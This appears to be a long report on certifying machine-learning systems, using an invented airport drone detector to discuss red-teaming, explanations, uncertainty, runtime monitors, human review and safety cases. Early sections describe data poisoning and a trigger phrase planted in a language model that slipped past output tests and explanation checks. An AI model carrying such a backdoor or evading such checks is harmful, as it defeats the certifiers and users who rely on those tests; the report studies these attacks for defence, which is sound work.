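Anyone who can alter the training data may be able to control what the model learns. An attacker might change labels to make the model worse overall, or plant a pattern that triggers a chosen answer. Smith and colleagues describe a published example in which a sticker made a model misread a stop sign. An attacker can also manipulate a model's input without changing the model itself, sometimes in ways people don't notice. Defences against both kinds of attack have had limited success.

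Some attacks bypass the learning. Someone could replace the saved model file or raise the score at which the system sounds an alarm. If the illustrative detector normally alerts at a score of 0.5 and someone changes the setting to 0.99, it will miss many drones even though the model is the one the certifier approved. The certifier therefore needs evidence about who can change the data, the model file and the settings, and how the airport would notice a change.

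Smith and colleagues propose a red-team assessment, in which specialists attack the system with its owner's permission. The team agrees on the scope and the kind of attacker to imitate, gathers information, and finds the points where someone could influence the model. It then plans and carries out attacks and traces their effects on the whole system. Finally, it judges how much each weakness matters to the system's purpose and recommends repairs. The team should include people who know the application as well as machine learning specialists. At the airport, the team would check whether a manipulated image prevents the controller from getting an alarm, or whether the radar detects the drone anyway.

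If a red team finds no problems, a different team, or the same team with more time or access, might still find some. The assessment is more informative if the team can see the training data and the design decisions, which are hard to work out from the finished system.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods try to show what a model's answer depended on, for instance by highlighting the pixels that contributed most to the answer "drone". *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that certifiers need this kind of evidence because output tests cannot replace it.

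Their proof starts with a reliable model and a copy that differs only in giving a large weight to an input that is always zero in the test data. The two models give identical outputs on those data, so they score the same on accuracy, calibration and any other measure of outputs. The copy fails when that input is nonzero in use. In a small artificial demonstration, the reliable model was 82 percent accurate in use and the copy 41 percent. For the drone detector, the input could be a marking that no test drone carried.

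Shakhovska and colleagues also tried this kind of attack on real data, 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels reporting on war. The model predicted from the text which messages people would forward most. The researchers planted a rare cue in some of the heavily forwarded training messages and later added it to other messages. At the strongest setting, the model wrongly classified 88 percent of these as likely to spread, compared with 28 percent without the attack. Its accuracy on held-out data rose from 73 to 89 percent, because the cue made those messages easier to classify too.

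One study used a profile of how much a model relied on each feature of the text as an explanation, and measured the profile's distance from a reference profile, with 0 meaning no change. The distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger, and was closely correlated with the attack's success. However, the study uses an acceptance limit of 0.20 elsewhere, and a certifier who applied that limit here would have passed the compromised model.

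The explanation check was better at revealing a shortage of training data. When the researchers cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.33, well over the limit, while a standard check on the model's uncertainty estimates still gave a good result. As the news changed over the following months, the uncertainty check's results got worse, but the explanations stayed almost the same. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, which supports the claim that the two checks catch different problems.

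The result for a language model is less encouraging. The researchers adapted a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the Telegram task and planted a trigger phrase, which came to work almost every time. The output tests did not detect it, and neither did the explanation check, because the messages used for that check did not contain the phrase. The researchers ran the experiment only once at each attack strength and present the case as a limit of their method.

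The theorem is correct about output tests on data that never contain the trigger, but it does not show that explanations will find the trigger. Another weakness of the measure is that it compares a model with a reference. If the reference model already relied on blue sky, a new version that did the same would look perfectly stable. A certifier who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits at the vendor's site or a third party that holds the weights. Records of where the training data came from would also help.

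Other researchers doubt that explanations describe the model correctly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is fairly optimistic about the explanations language models give of their own answers, but notes that an explanation can err by naming a feature that had no influence or by omitting one that did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that methods applied after training cannot guarantee a correct explanation, because nothing in ordinary training ties the explanation to the prediction. It adds that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary.

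Even a faithful explanation shows a scientist only what the model relies on, not whether the world works that way, according to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026). Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, see certification as one of the main uses for explanations, but warn that explanations can create "a false sense of understanding" and need rigorous validation themselves.

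At Sandia, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, propose to grade this work in the same way as the rest of a credibility assessment. Their levels, slightly condensed, are:

| Level | Consequence of the use | Explanations | Review | Assumptions that the model uses sensible relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | None | Judgement only | Relied on entirely |
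| 1 | Moderate | Some | Informal, internal | Many strong ones |
| 2 | High | Applied and assessed, for single outputs and the whole model | Formal, by another team in the same institution | Some |
| 3 | High, with the decision resting on the model | Comprehensively applied and assessed | By outside experts | No significant ones |

From level 1 upwards, developers who choose a model that people cannot interpret directly must also explain why a simpler one would not do, with more rigour at each level. This is sensible because a simpler model might make some of the explanation work unnecessary. The proposal also rightly prevents a project from earning a high grade with an unexamined heat map. However, as Goode and colleagues acknowledge, the field has no agreed standards for explanations and few tools for assessing them, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a project has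 reached level 2. They designed the scale for scientific models and leave open whether it suits machine learning in general.

For now, explanations are more useful for choosing tests than as evidence that a model would pass them. If the highlighted pixels in 30 of 100 drone images lie mostly in the sky, the airport has a good reason to schedule extra test flights under cloud, and a certifier can use the miss rate on those flights as evidence. The airport should test under cloud even if the highlights all fall on the drones.

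## Catching wrong outputs in use: uncertainty estimates, monitors and human review

Testing estimates how often the illustrative detector will be wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which of next year's 100,000 verdicts will be wrong. The airport could accept a less accurate model if it could pick out doubtful verdicts as they occur. Developers can attach an uncertainty estimate to each output in several ways, but the estimate improves safety only if it triggers an action, such as a second look by a person.

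### What a deferral rule achieves

The version of the detector that misses 2 percent of drones has four times the miss rate the airport allows. Suppose the software sends the 5 percent of tracks with the highest uncertainty to a member of staff, who watches the recording and decides whether it shows a drone. That makes 5,000 reviews a year, or about 14 a day. If those tracks contain 75 percent of the drones the detector would have missed, and the reviewers recognise all of them, the miss rate falls to 0.5 percent, which just meets the limit. If they recognise only 90 percent of them, the miss rate falls to 0.65 percent, which still exceeds the limit.

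| Share of the misses among the deferred tracks | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50% | 0.65% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 1.20% | 1.28% | 1.60% |
| 5% (tracks picked at random) | 1.90% | 1.91% | 1.95% |

The certifier needs to know what share of the errors the rule catches and what share of those the next step corrects. Developers more often report other properties of their uncertainty estimates.

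The system can respond to an uncertain output without involving a person. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which is cautious and gives the cameras a better view. At the airport, the software could point a zoom camera at a doubtful track before interrupting anyone.

### Calibration error and ensembles

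The usual measure of an uncertainty estimate is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the outputs into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Suppose 900 tracks score 0.99 and 98 percent of those verdicts are right, while 100 tracks score 0.80 and only half are right. The gaps are 1 point and 30 points, so the calibration error is 3.9 points, which looks acceptable even though the detector is badly overconfident about the hard tracks. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how the tester chooses the bins.

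A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. At the example airport, 20 of 100,000 objects are drones, so a detector that gave every object a 0.0002 probability of being a drone would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone find one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because a deferral rule depends on that separation.

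An ensemble is one common way to get that separation. The developer trains several models, often five, from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The models usually agree on familiar inputs and may differ where the training data don't determine the answer. But because they learned from the same pictures, they can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

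Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive to certifiers. Instead of one label it gives a set of labels, or for numerical predictions an interval. A developer could apply it to the drone detector like this:

1. Set aside *n* labelled objects that the model did not train on, and choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 1 percent.
2. Give each object a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label, for instance one minus the probability the model gave that label.
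3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 objects and α = 1 percent, this is the 990th score.
4. For each new object, keep every label whose score is no higher than that cutoff.

Most sets will contain one label. When a set contains both "drone" and "other", the software can send the track for review. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

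The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad one will produce many two-label sets. It requires the calibration objects and the new object to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but a track from November is not exchangeable with a calibration set from July.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 10 percent of drones fly at dusk, the sets could contain the right label for 90 percent of the dusk drones and 100 percent of the others, for 99 percent coverage overall. If half the drones later fly at dusk, coverage drops to 95 percent. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem, in which coverage falls below the target when harder conditions become more common than they were in the calibration data.

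The average can even hide a complete failure on drones. Only 0.02 percent of the objects at the airport are drones, so if the developer calibrates on ordinary traffic, sets that never contain the label "drone" could still satisfy a 99 percent guarantee. The developer has to calibrate separately on drones, using at least 99 of them for a 99 percent guarantee, and repeat this for drones at dusk if they need a separate guarantee.

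Repeated measurements of the same thing also break the guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports coverage for predictions of jet engines' remaining life, where the target was 95 percent. The simplest conformal method covered 96 percent of cases when it was calibrated on whole engines left out of training. When it was calibrated on single readings, mostly from engines that were also in the training data, coverage on new engines fell to 90 percent, and to 78 percent in the worst group. The rule of keeping each flight's images in a single set therefore applies to the detector's calibration data too.

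### When conditions shift

In their main experiment, Lawal and colleagues compared twelve uncertainty methods on seven public engineering data sets, testing them in the conditions the models had trained on, in a different mix of those conditions, and in conditions with little or no training data. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases on every data set. With the different mix, average coverage fell modestly, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 points below that average. In the new conditions, the eleven methods that always gave an answer covered between 40 and 75 percent of cases on average.

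This happened with one of the data sets, where the researchers trained models to predict the heating needs of buildings with up to 25 percent glazing and tested them at 40 percent. The intervals from two of the conformal methods contained 3 and 4 percent of the true values, because the underlying models could only give the predictions they had learned for 25 percent, and calibration had widened the intervals by an amount that was right for 25 percent.

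The ensembles failed differently. Their intervals covered only 60 percent of cases, but were still wider where the errors were larger. A rule that defers the most uncertain 5 percent of tracks only needs the tracks to be ranked correctly, so it might still work when a change in conditions breaks a coverage guarantee. Another method reweights the calibration data to resemble the new conditions and gives no answer when it cannot. It gave no answer for 85 percent of the cases in new conditions. This is reasonable, but an airport would then need another way to watch for drones most of the time.

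Coverage has also fallen far short of its target in other fields. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a 90 percent coverage target. Four met it on the original patients, but coverage was below 25 percent for all five in a second group. In *SteelAgent* (2026), intervals for the strength of steel had the same target, but their coverage was 37.6 percent when the test data came from a source the developers had held out.

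Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained models on satellite images with simulated cloud and other degradation. Neither ensembles nor temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, made up for the resulting loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. They also let the models decline to answer when confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still answered almost every time, and on average 15 percent of the answers were right. A rule that sent low-confidence outputs to human reviewers would therefore have caught almost none of these errors.

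Other studies are more encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner, across eight image classification tasks. They found that ensembles were among the most effective ways to keep models calibrated under shift, especially when the developer started from a large pretrained model. However, improvements under shift often made calibration worse in ordinary conditions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models stayed much better calibrated than older ones on a deliberately difficult set of pictures. These results are compatible with those of Lehmann and colleagues, because a method can beat the alternatives and still fall well short of what a safety argument needs. A certifier should ask for uncertainty results for each scenario separately and give no credit for untested scenarios.

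### Unfamiliar inputs and silent misses

Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs unlike the training data. Most methods flag an input when the model has low confidence in its label or produces unusual internal values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither sign means the input is unlike the training data. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that separate the two animals. In one test, a standard method had to detect pictures of dogs using a model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The model had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and the method ranked a dog as more unusual than a picture of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

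Missed objects are another problem, because a detector that finds nothing has no detection to attach an uncertainty to. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a detector that found 64.3 percent of the people in a set of photographs. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs barely helped. The detector found about 65 percent of the people in the images they accepted. The researchers then trained a monitor specifically to predict missed people, by comparing the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision model. With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5 percent of the images where the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the accepted images.

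A monitor trained to detect the failure that matters clearly works better than one that looks for unusual inputs. But the gain was smaller when images differed from the training data. The percentage rose from 66.1 to 71.4 in bad weather, and from 29.1 to 34.2 on average across six unfamiliar kinds of image, most of them artistic. All these percentages also exclude the people in rejected images, whom someone or something else still has to find.

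### Uncertainty in drone detection

Darling and colleagues at Sandia have tried uncertainty estimates on drone detection, as a test case for their proposed maturity framework. Real footage of every combination of drone, terrain, weather and light would be expensive to collect, so they generate synthetic images in which they control all of these, along with birds and other clutter. They measure uncertainty mainly with ensembles, generate more images like the ones that caused high uncertainty, retrain the models and measure again. In their preliminary results, a model is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high.

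This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the uncertainty estimates are useful. It would exist whether the most uncertain 5 percent of tracks held 75 percent of the misses or only 15 percent, and 15 percent would be nearly worthless to the airport. The images were also synthetic, so the models may all agree about a real drone that looks like none of those images, even when they are wrong. Darling and colleagues have not yet worked out which features, such as lighting or terrain, drive the uncertainty. They also leave open at what level of uncertainty a system should raise an alert, refuse to decide or switch to a fallback, and whether that level should differ between military and civilian airspace.

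Purpose-built uncertainty scores can be worse at flagging errors than the detection score that any detector already produces. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained drone detectors to output a separate measure of how little evidence supported each answer. Among confident detections in paired colour and infrared video, this measure ranked a wrong detection as more doubtful than a right one 82 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the ordinary detection score. In another test, on thermal video, discarding detections with high uncertainty removed 17 correct ones for every false one. A developer who proposes a purpose-built uncertainty method should have to show that it outperforms the ordinary score.

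In principle, the airport can derive its threshold from the risk calculation. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the misses deferred to them, the deferred tracks must contain at least 83 percent of all misses to bring the miss rate down from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The airport would lower the threshold until they do, then check that the staff can handle the workload. The share of misses that are deferred is hard to measure, because a detector with a 2 percent miss rate misses only about 12 drones in 600 test flights. If nine of those 12 are among the deferred tracks, the best estimate is 75 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 percent. If the airport has used those flights to choose the threshold, it needs new flights to test it.

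### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the model in use and triggers a fallback when its output should not be relied on. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine, and tried one of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The percentages below follow from their results:

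| What the monitor examines | Errors it rejected | All images it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational domain | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Whether the image's brightness, colour and detail resemble the training images | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Whether the model's internal values resemble those behind its correct answers | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three together | 48.0% | 40.8% |

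Rejecting nearly half the errors is not much better than chance here, because a monitor that rejected 40.8 percent of images at random would also reject about 40.8 percent of the errors. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the model was still wrong 17.7 percent of the time. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance on its own. However, the first monitor works as intended whenever it rejects an image from outside the operational domain, even if the model got that image right. It also applies fixed rules to position data, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods.

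On images degraded with medium noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

A monitor therefore needs its own requirements, its own test data and its own error rates for each scenario, like the model it checks. For monitors that detect novelty, the National Academies committee suggests keeping some novel types out of the development data and measuring how many the monitor flags. The airport could hold back all fixed-wing drones, for example. But the result applies to new types encountered in use only if they resemble those held back, and the committee acknowledges that nobody can check this before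 deployment.

Certification also needs evidence of how well the fallback performs. Suppose that when a monitor rejects the camera's output, the airport returns to lookouts, who miss 40 percent of drones. If this happens 30 percent of the time, the lookouts alone add 12 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and the airport would be safer without the monitor unless the detector would miss more than 40 percent of drones at those times. Using the lookouts even 1 percent of the time adds 0.4 points, most of what the limit allows. When the fallback is weak, needless rejections therefore reduce safety as well as availability, though engineers usually consider only their effect on availability.

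Simple monitors are enough to catch some faults. If the camera froze, as in the airport's hazard analysis, the learned model's confidence would stay high, but a few lines of ordinary software could detect that the picture had stopped changing.

### The people in the loop

In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency notes that operators may trust a system too much or too little. It asks for a workable role for the human operator that covers training, responsibility, alerts, overriding the system and recovering from its errors. It also wants authorities to ask whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

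In the invented airport example, the deferred tracks contain 75 percent of the 0.4 drones a year that the detector misses, so a reviewer will meet one about once in 16,700 reviews, or once in three years. A reviewer who clicked "bird" every time would almost never be wrong. Darling and colleagues warn that false alarms also dull attention. The detector's 500 false alarms a year come on top of the 5,000 reviews, so deferring more tracks to catch more misses may lower the share that the reviewers catch.

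The airport can measure how often reviewers recognise a drone by mixing recordings from staged drone flights into their queue. If they recognise 29 out of 29, the airport can claim a catch rate above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. It should keep adding recordings after approval. Reviewers who see a drone every week will probably be more alert than reviewers who see one every three years, so the measured rate applies only while the airport continues to add them.

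Reviewers also need time. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers two kilometres in a little over two minutes. One review might take 15 seconds, which leaves plenty of time when there are few doubtful tracks. But if a flock of gulls produces 20 at once, reviewing them one after another takes five minutes. The system therefore needs a rule for tracks that nobody has judged in time. The cautious choice is to treat them as drones, but the airport then has to count the extra runway closures.

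Over-reliance can increase the risk outside the review queue. The figure of one collision per 1,000 missed drones depends on pilots and controllers spotting some of the drones that the system misses. If controllers stopped looking out of the window because the screen showed "clear", and the figure rose to one in 500, the collision rate would double with no change in the detector. At a miss rate of 0.65 percent, the airport would expect a collision about every 3,800 years instead of every 7,700.

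Tests of the model alone cannot reveal any of this, so the people and the software have to be tested together. The Swedish mammography trial did so, but its combined results do not show how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the software gave a low score. A certifier would want to know this rate, since a later version of the software could raise it.

For the detector, the certifier should ask for a trial of the whole chain under normal conditions, with the usual staff, shifts and birds. Flights should be staged at times the staff do not know, and late warnings should count as misses. If 598 of these flights produce no miss, the airport has direct evidence that it meets its 0.5 percent limit, without having to estimate separately how well the uncertainty score and the reviewers work. Some of the flights should take place while a monitor has switched the camera off, so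 that the trial also tests the fallback.

The certifier should also ask to see the staffing plan, the training records and the rule for overriding the system. EASA notes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Reviewing 5 percent of the tracks falls far short of that, so the developer cannot use human review to justify skipping the checks on the model.

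## Combining the evidence into one judgement: safety cases and maturity levels

The certifier of the illustrative detector now has results from test flights, a review of the training data, a red-team report, error rates for the monitors and a staffing plan. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence together justifies switching the system on. One way to decide is for the developer to write a safety case, which sets out the argument from the evidence to the conclusion so that others can challenge it. Another is for an assessor to give each property a maturity level, based on how thoroughly the developer has assessed that property.

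### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system misses at most 0.5 percent of drones". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result. The argument is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim. People writing a safety case usually start from one broad claim and split it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many draw the result as a tree.

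Some safety cases also record the doubts that people have raised, which specialists call defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which is open to doubt because there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They reviewed 46 papers, found that engineers record such doubts inconsistently, and designed a standard card with 16 criteria. The card shows who raised the doubt, how serious it is, what the team did about it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. The researchers have tried the card on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use it.

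A small case for the invented detector might have this top claim: "In daylight and clear air, drones that this version of the system misses will cause at most one collision in 10,000 years at this airport." Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 drones a year come within range | Radar, patrol and police records | Nobody has counted the drones that nobody saw |
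| The system misses at most 0.5 percent of them | 598 staged flights without a miss, run by an independent tester | The tester flew only models on sale last year |
| At most one missed drone in 1,000 leads to a collision | Specialists' study of flight paths | Controllers may look out of the window less once they have the screen |
| Staff will notice if the camera stops working | Tests of the frozen-picture check | Dirt on the lens does not trigger the check |

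The argument is that 20 × 0.5 percent × 1/1,000 gives one collision in 10,000 years. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see a gap in the evidence. All four claims could be true and the top claim still false, because the system's few misses might all happen on the landing path, where a miss is most likely to cause a collision. The case therefore needs a fifth claim, backed by evidence, that misses are no more common where they are most dangerous than elsewhere.

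The doubts also affect one another. Suppose the airport runs a radar survey to settle the first one and finds 30 drones a year instead of 20. The permitted miss rate then falls to 0.33 percent, and the tester needs about 900 flights without a miss, more than the 598 already flown.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine learning component. Engineers work through six stages alongside development:

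1. **Scoping.** They decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, taking account of any backups and of the people who supervise it.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into something measurable. In one example, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that would fit.
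3. **Data.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train several candidate models, choose one and log the reasons for every important decision.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data the developers have not seen.
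6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the real system and test it again there.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in an argument template with the evidence they have produced. If something fails, they return to an earlier stage. For instance, if a model does badly in bright sunlight, they may need to go back to the third stage and collect more pictures. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the value of written data requirements with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from male patients. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem before training.

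*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car's emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports 34 pieces of evidence for this one component. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers still do most of the process by hand, and that it concentrates on development and does not fully deal with systems that keep learning in use.

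A more important limit for a certifier is that AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input. Its argument explicitly assumes that somebody else has set the component's safety requirements correctly. If the airport had mistakenly allowed the detector to miss 5 percent of drones, the developer could complete all six stages perfectly and still deliver a dangerous system. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a separate safety case for the whole system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and say that generative models are outside their main concern.

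*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cars that follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "reverse" or "overtake". It provides one argument template for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for showing that it carries out safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first argument. The paper's worked example runs only in a simulator.

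### Templates for other AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. Researchers often claim that a system is "no worse" than an existing one without saying how good the existing one is or how large a difference would matter. They seldom state what makes their evidence good enough, such as how independent or recent it is. At most a tenth of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release.

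Lee and colleagues propose templates in which authors must fill in these missing items. Each template combines a type of claim, a type of argument and suitable evidence. A claim can be that the system is safe outright, safe within stated limits, or unable to do harm, for example because it has no network access. They then assemble the pieces into four patterns for situations that older safety cases handle badly: developers discover abilities only after training, nobody knows the right answers, the system keeps changing, or the authority uses several thresholds that may conflict.

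Lee and colleagues demonstrate the pattern for cases where the right answer is unknown on a government pilot that evaluates bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, replaces one of them. On 200 artificial bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, while the human and the model were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time. The limit was 5 percent, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one.

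The example shows how a tidy case can be weak. Two reviewers who make the same mistake agree perfectly, so consistency is weak evidence that the right company wins the contract. The limit is also looser than the claim. The new process would have passed with an inconsistency rate of 4.5 percent, which is one and a half times the rate for two people. A good reason to use the templates is that they put the claim, the limit and the evidence on the page, so someone checking the case can find both problems in a few minutes.

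### Language models as reviewers

Most safety cases are much harder to check. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of so much material tend to comment on the presentation rather than the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues used four language models from 2024 and early 2025 to review four published cases, producing 960 reviews over repeated runs. The models were best at finding notation errors. On a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful), the best model averaged 1.55 for these errors when given step-by-step instructions, but 2.7 for criticising the argument. In the case for a pump that delivers painkillers, that model correctly found that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. Another model wrongly reported the same fault in the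 claim about underinfusion, apparently because the two claims had the same label.

All four models missed some unsupported claims, which is a serious failing in a reviewer. Their scores for the cases agreed about as often as chance would predict. They also criticised references to outside documents they had not been given. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer of these errors, but they still cannot judge a test report they have not received.

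Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed little on the quality of doubts written by a language model. Even so, a doubt takes little effort to check and may reveal a real gap, so the airport could reasonably use several models to generate possible doubts about the detector's case and have a person examine each one. It should not treat a model's positive assessment as evidence that the case is sound.

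### The Nimrod and Leveson's objections

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

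Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so, and may stop when there are enough to complete the document. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep the bias out.

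Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs with John Knight, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) starts from the observation that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and on what evidence. Leveson raises the problem of confirmation bias and suggests that safety cases can do harm even if their cost is ignored. Her most disputed claim is that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without safety cases.

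*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further complaints that people writing a case get little guidance on making a good argument, that the method works only where regulators are effective, and that a case does not clearly show how uncertain its conclusions are.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, so safety cases are not unusual in lacking such proof. Habli and Hawkins also helped to write AMLAS. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the documents but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) blames teams that treat the case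 as paperwork, and argues that better practice does not require new notations or tools.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 addresses the bias more directly. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers must look for reasons why each claim might be false, then either answer each doubt or openly accept the remaining risk. An argument may use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, splitting a claim into parts, calculating, and attaching evidence. Where a step needs justification, an extra claim, called a side claim, must provide it. In the detector's case, the claim that misses are no more common on the landing path is a side claim because it justifies the multiplication.

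The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This standard is hard for a learned detector to meet, since a new type of drone next year could overturn the judgement. The airport could meet it only by limiting the claim to known types and finding another safeguard for the rest. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that confirmation bias and the handling of leftover doubts remain problems in practice. A developer who has to list doubts can still list only those that are easy to answer. The certifier should therefore pay somebody outside the project to look for reasons to reject the case, and should publish that person's doubts along with the answers.

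### Sandia's maturity framework

The 2026 framework by Darling and colleagues uses seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, including the control of harmful bias. It pairs each characteristic with each of six stages of a system's life: requirements, data, training, testing, deployment and monitoring. An assessor would score each cell of the resulting 42-cell grid, such as "privacy at the deployment stage".

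They have written out the levels for only one property, robustness, and call them notional:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few tests and informal claims |
| 2 | Documented tests that cover the identified operating conditions |
| 3 | Systematic tests, with measurements used to choose scenarios, and numerical bounds on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees checked across the operational domain, and monitors that act on measurements |
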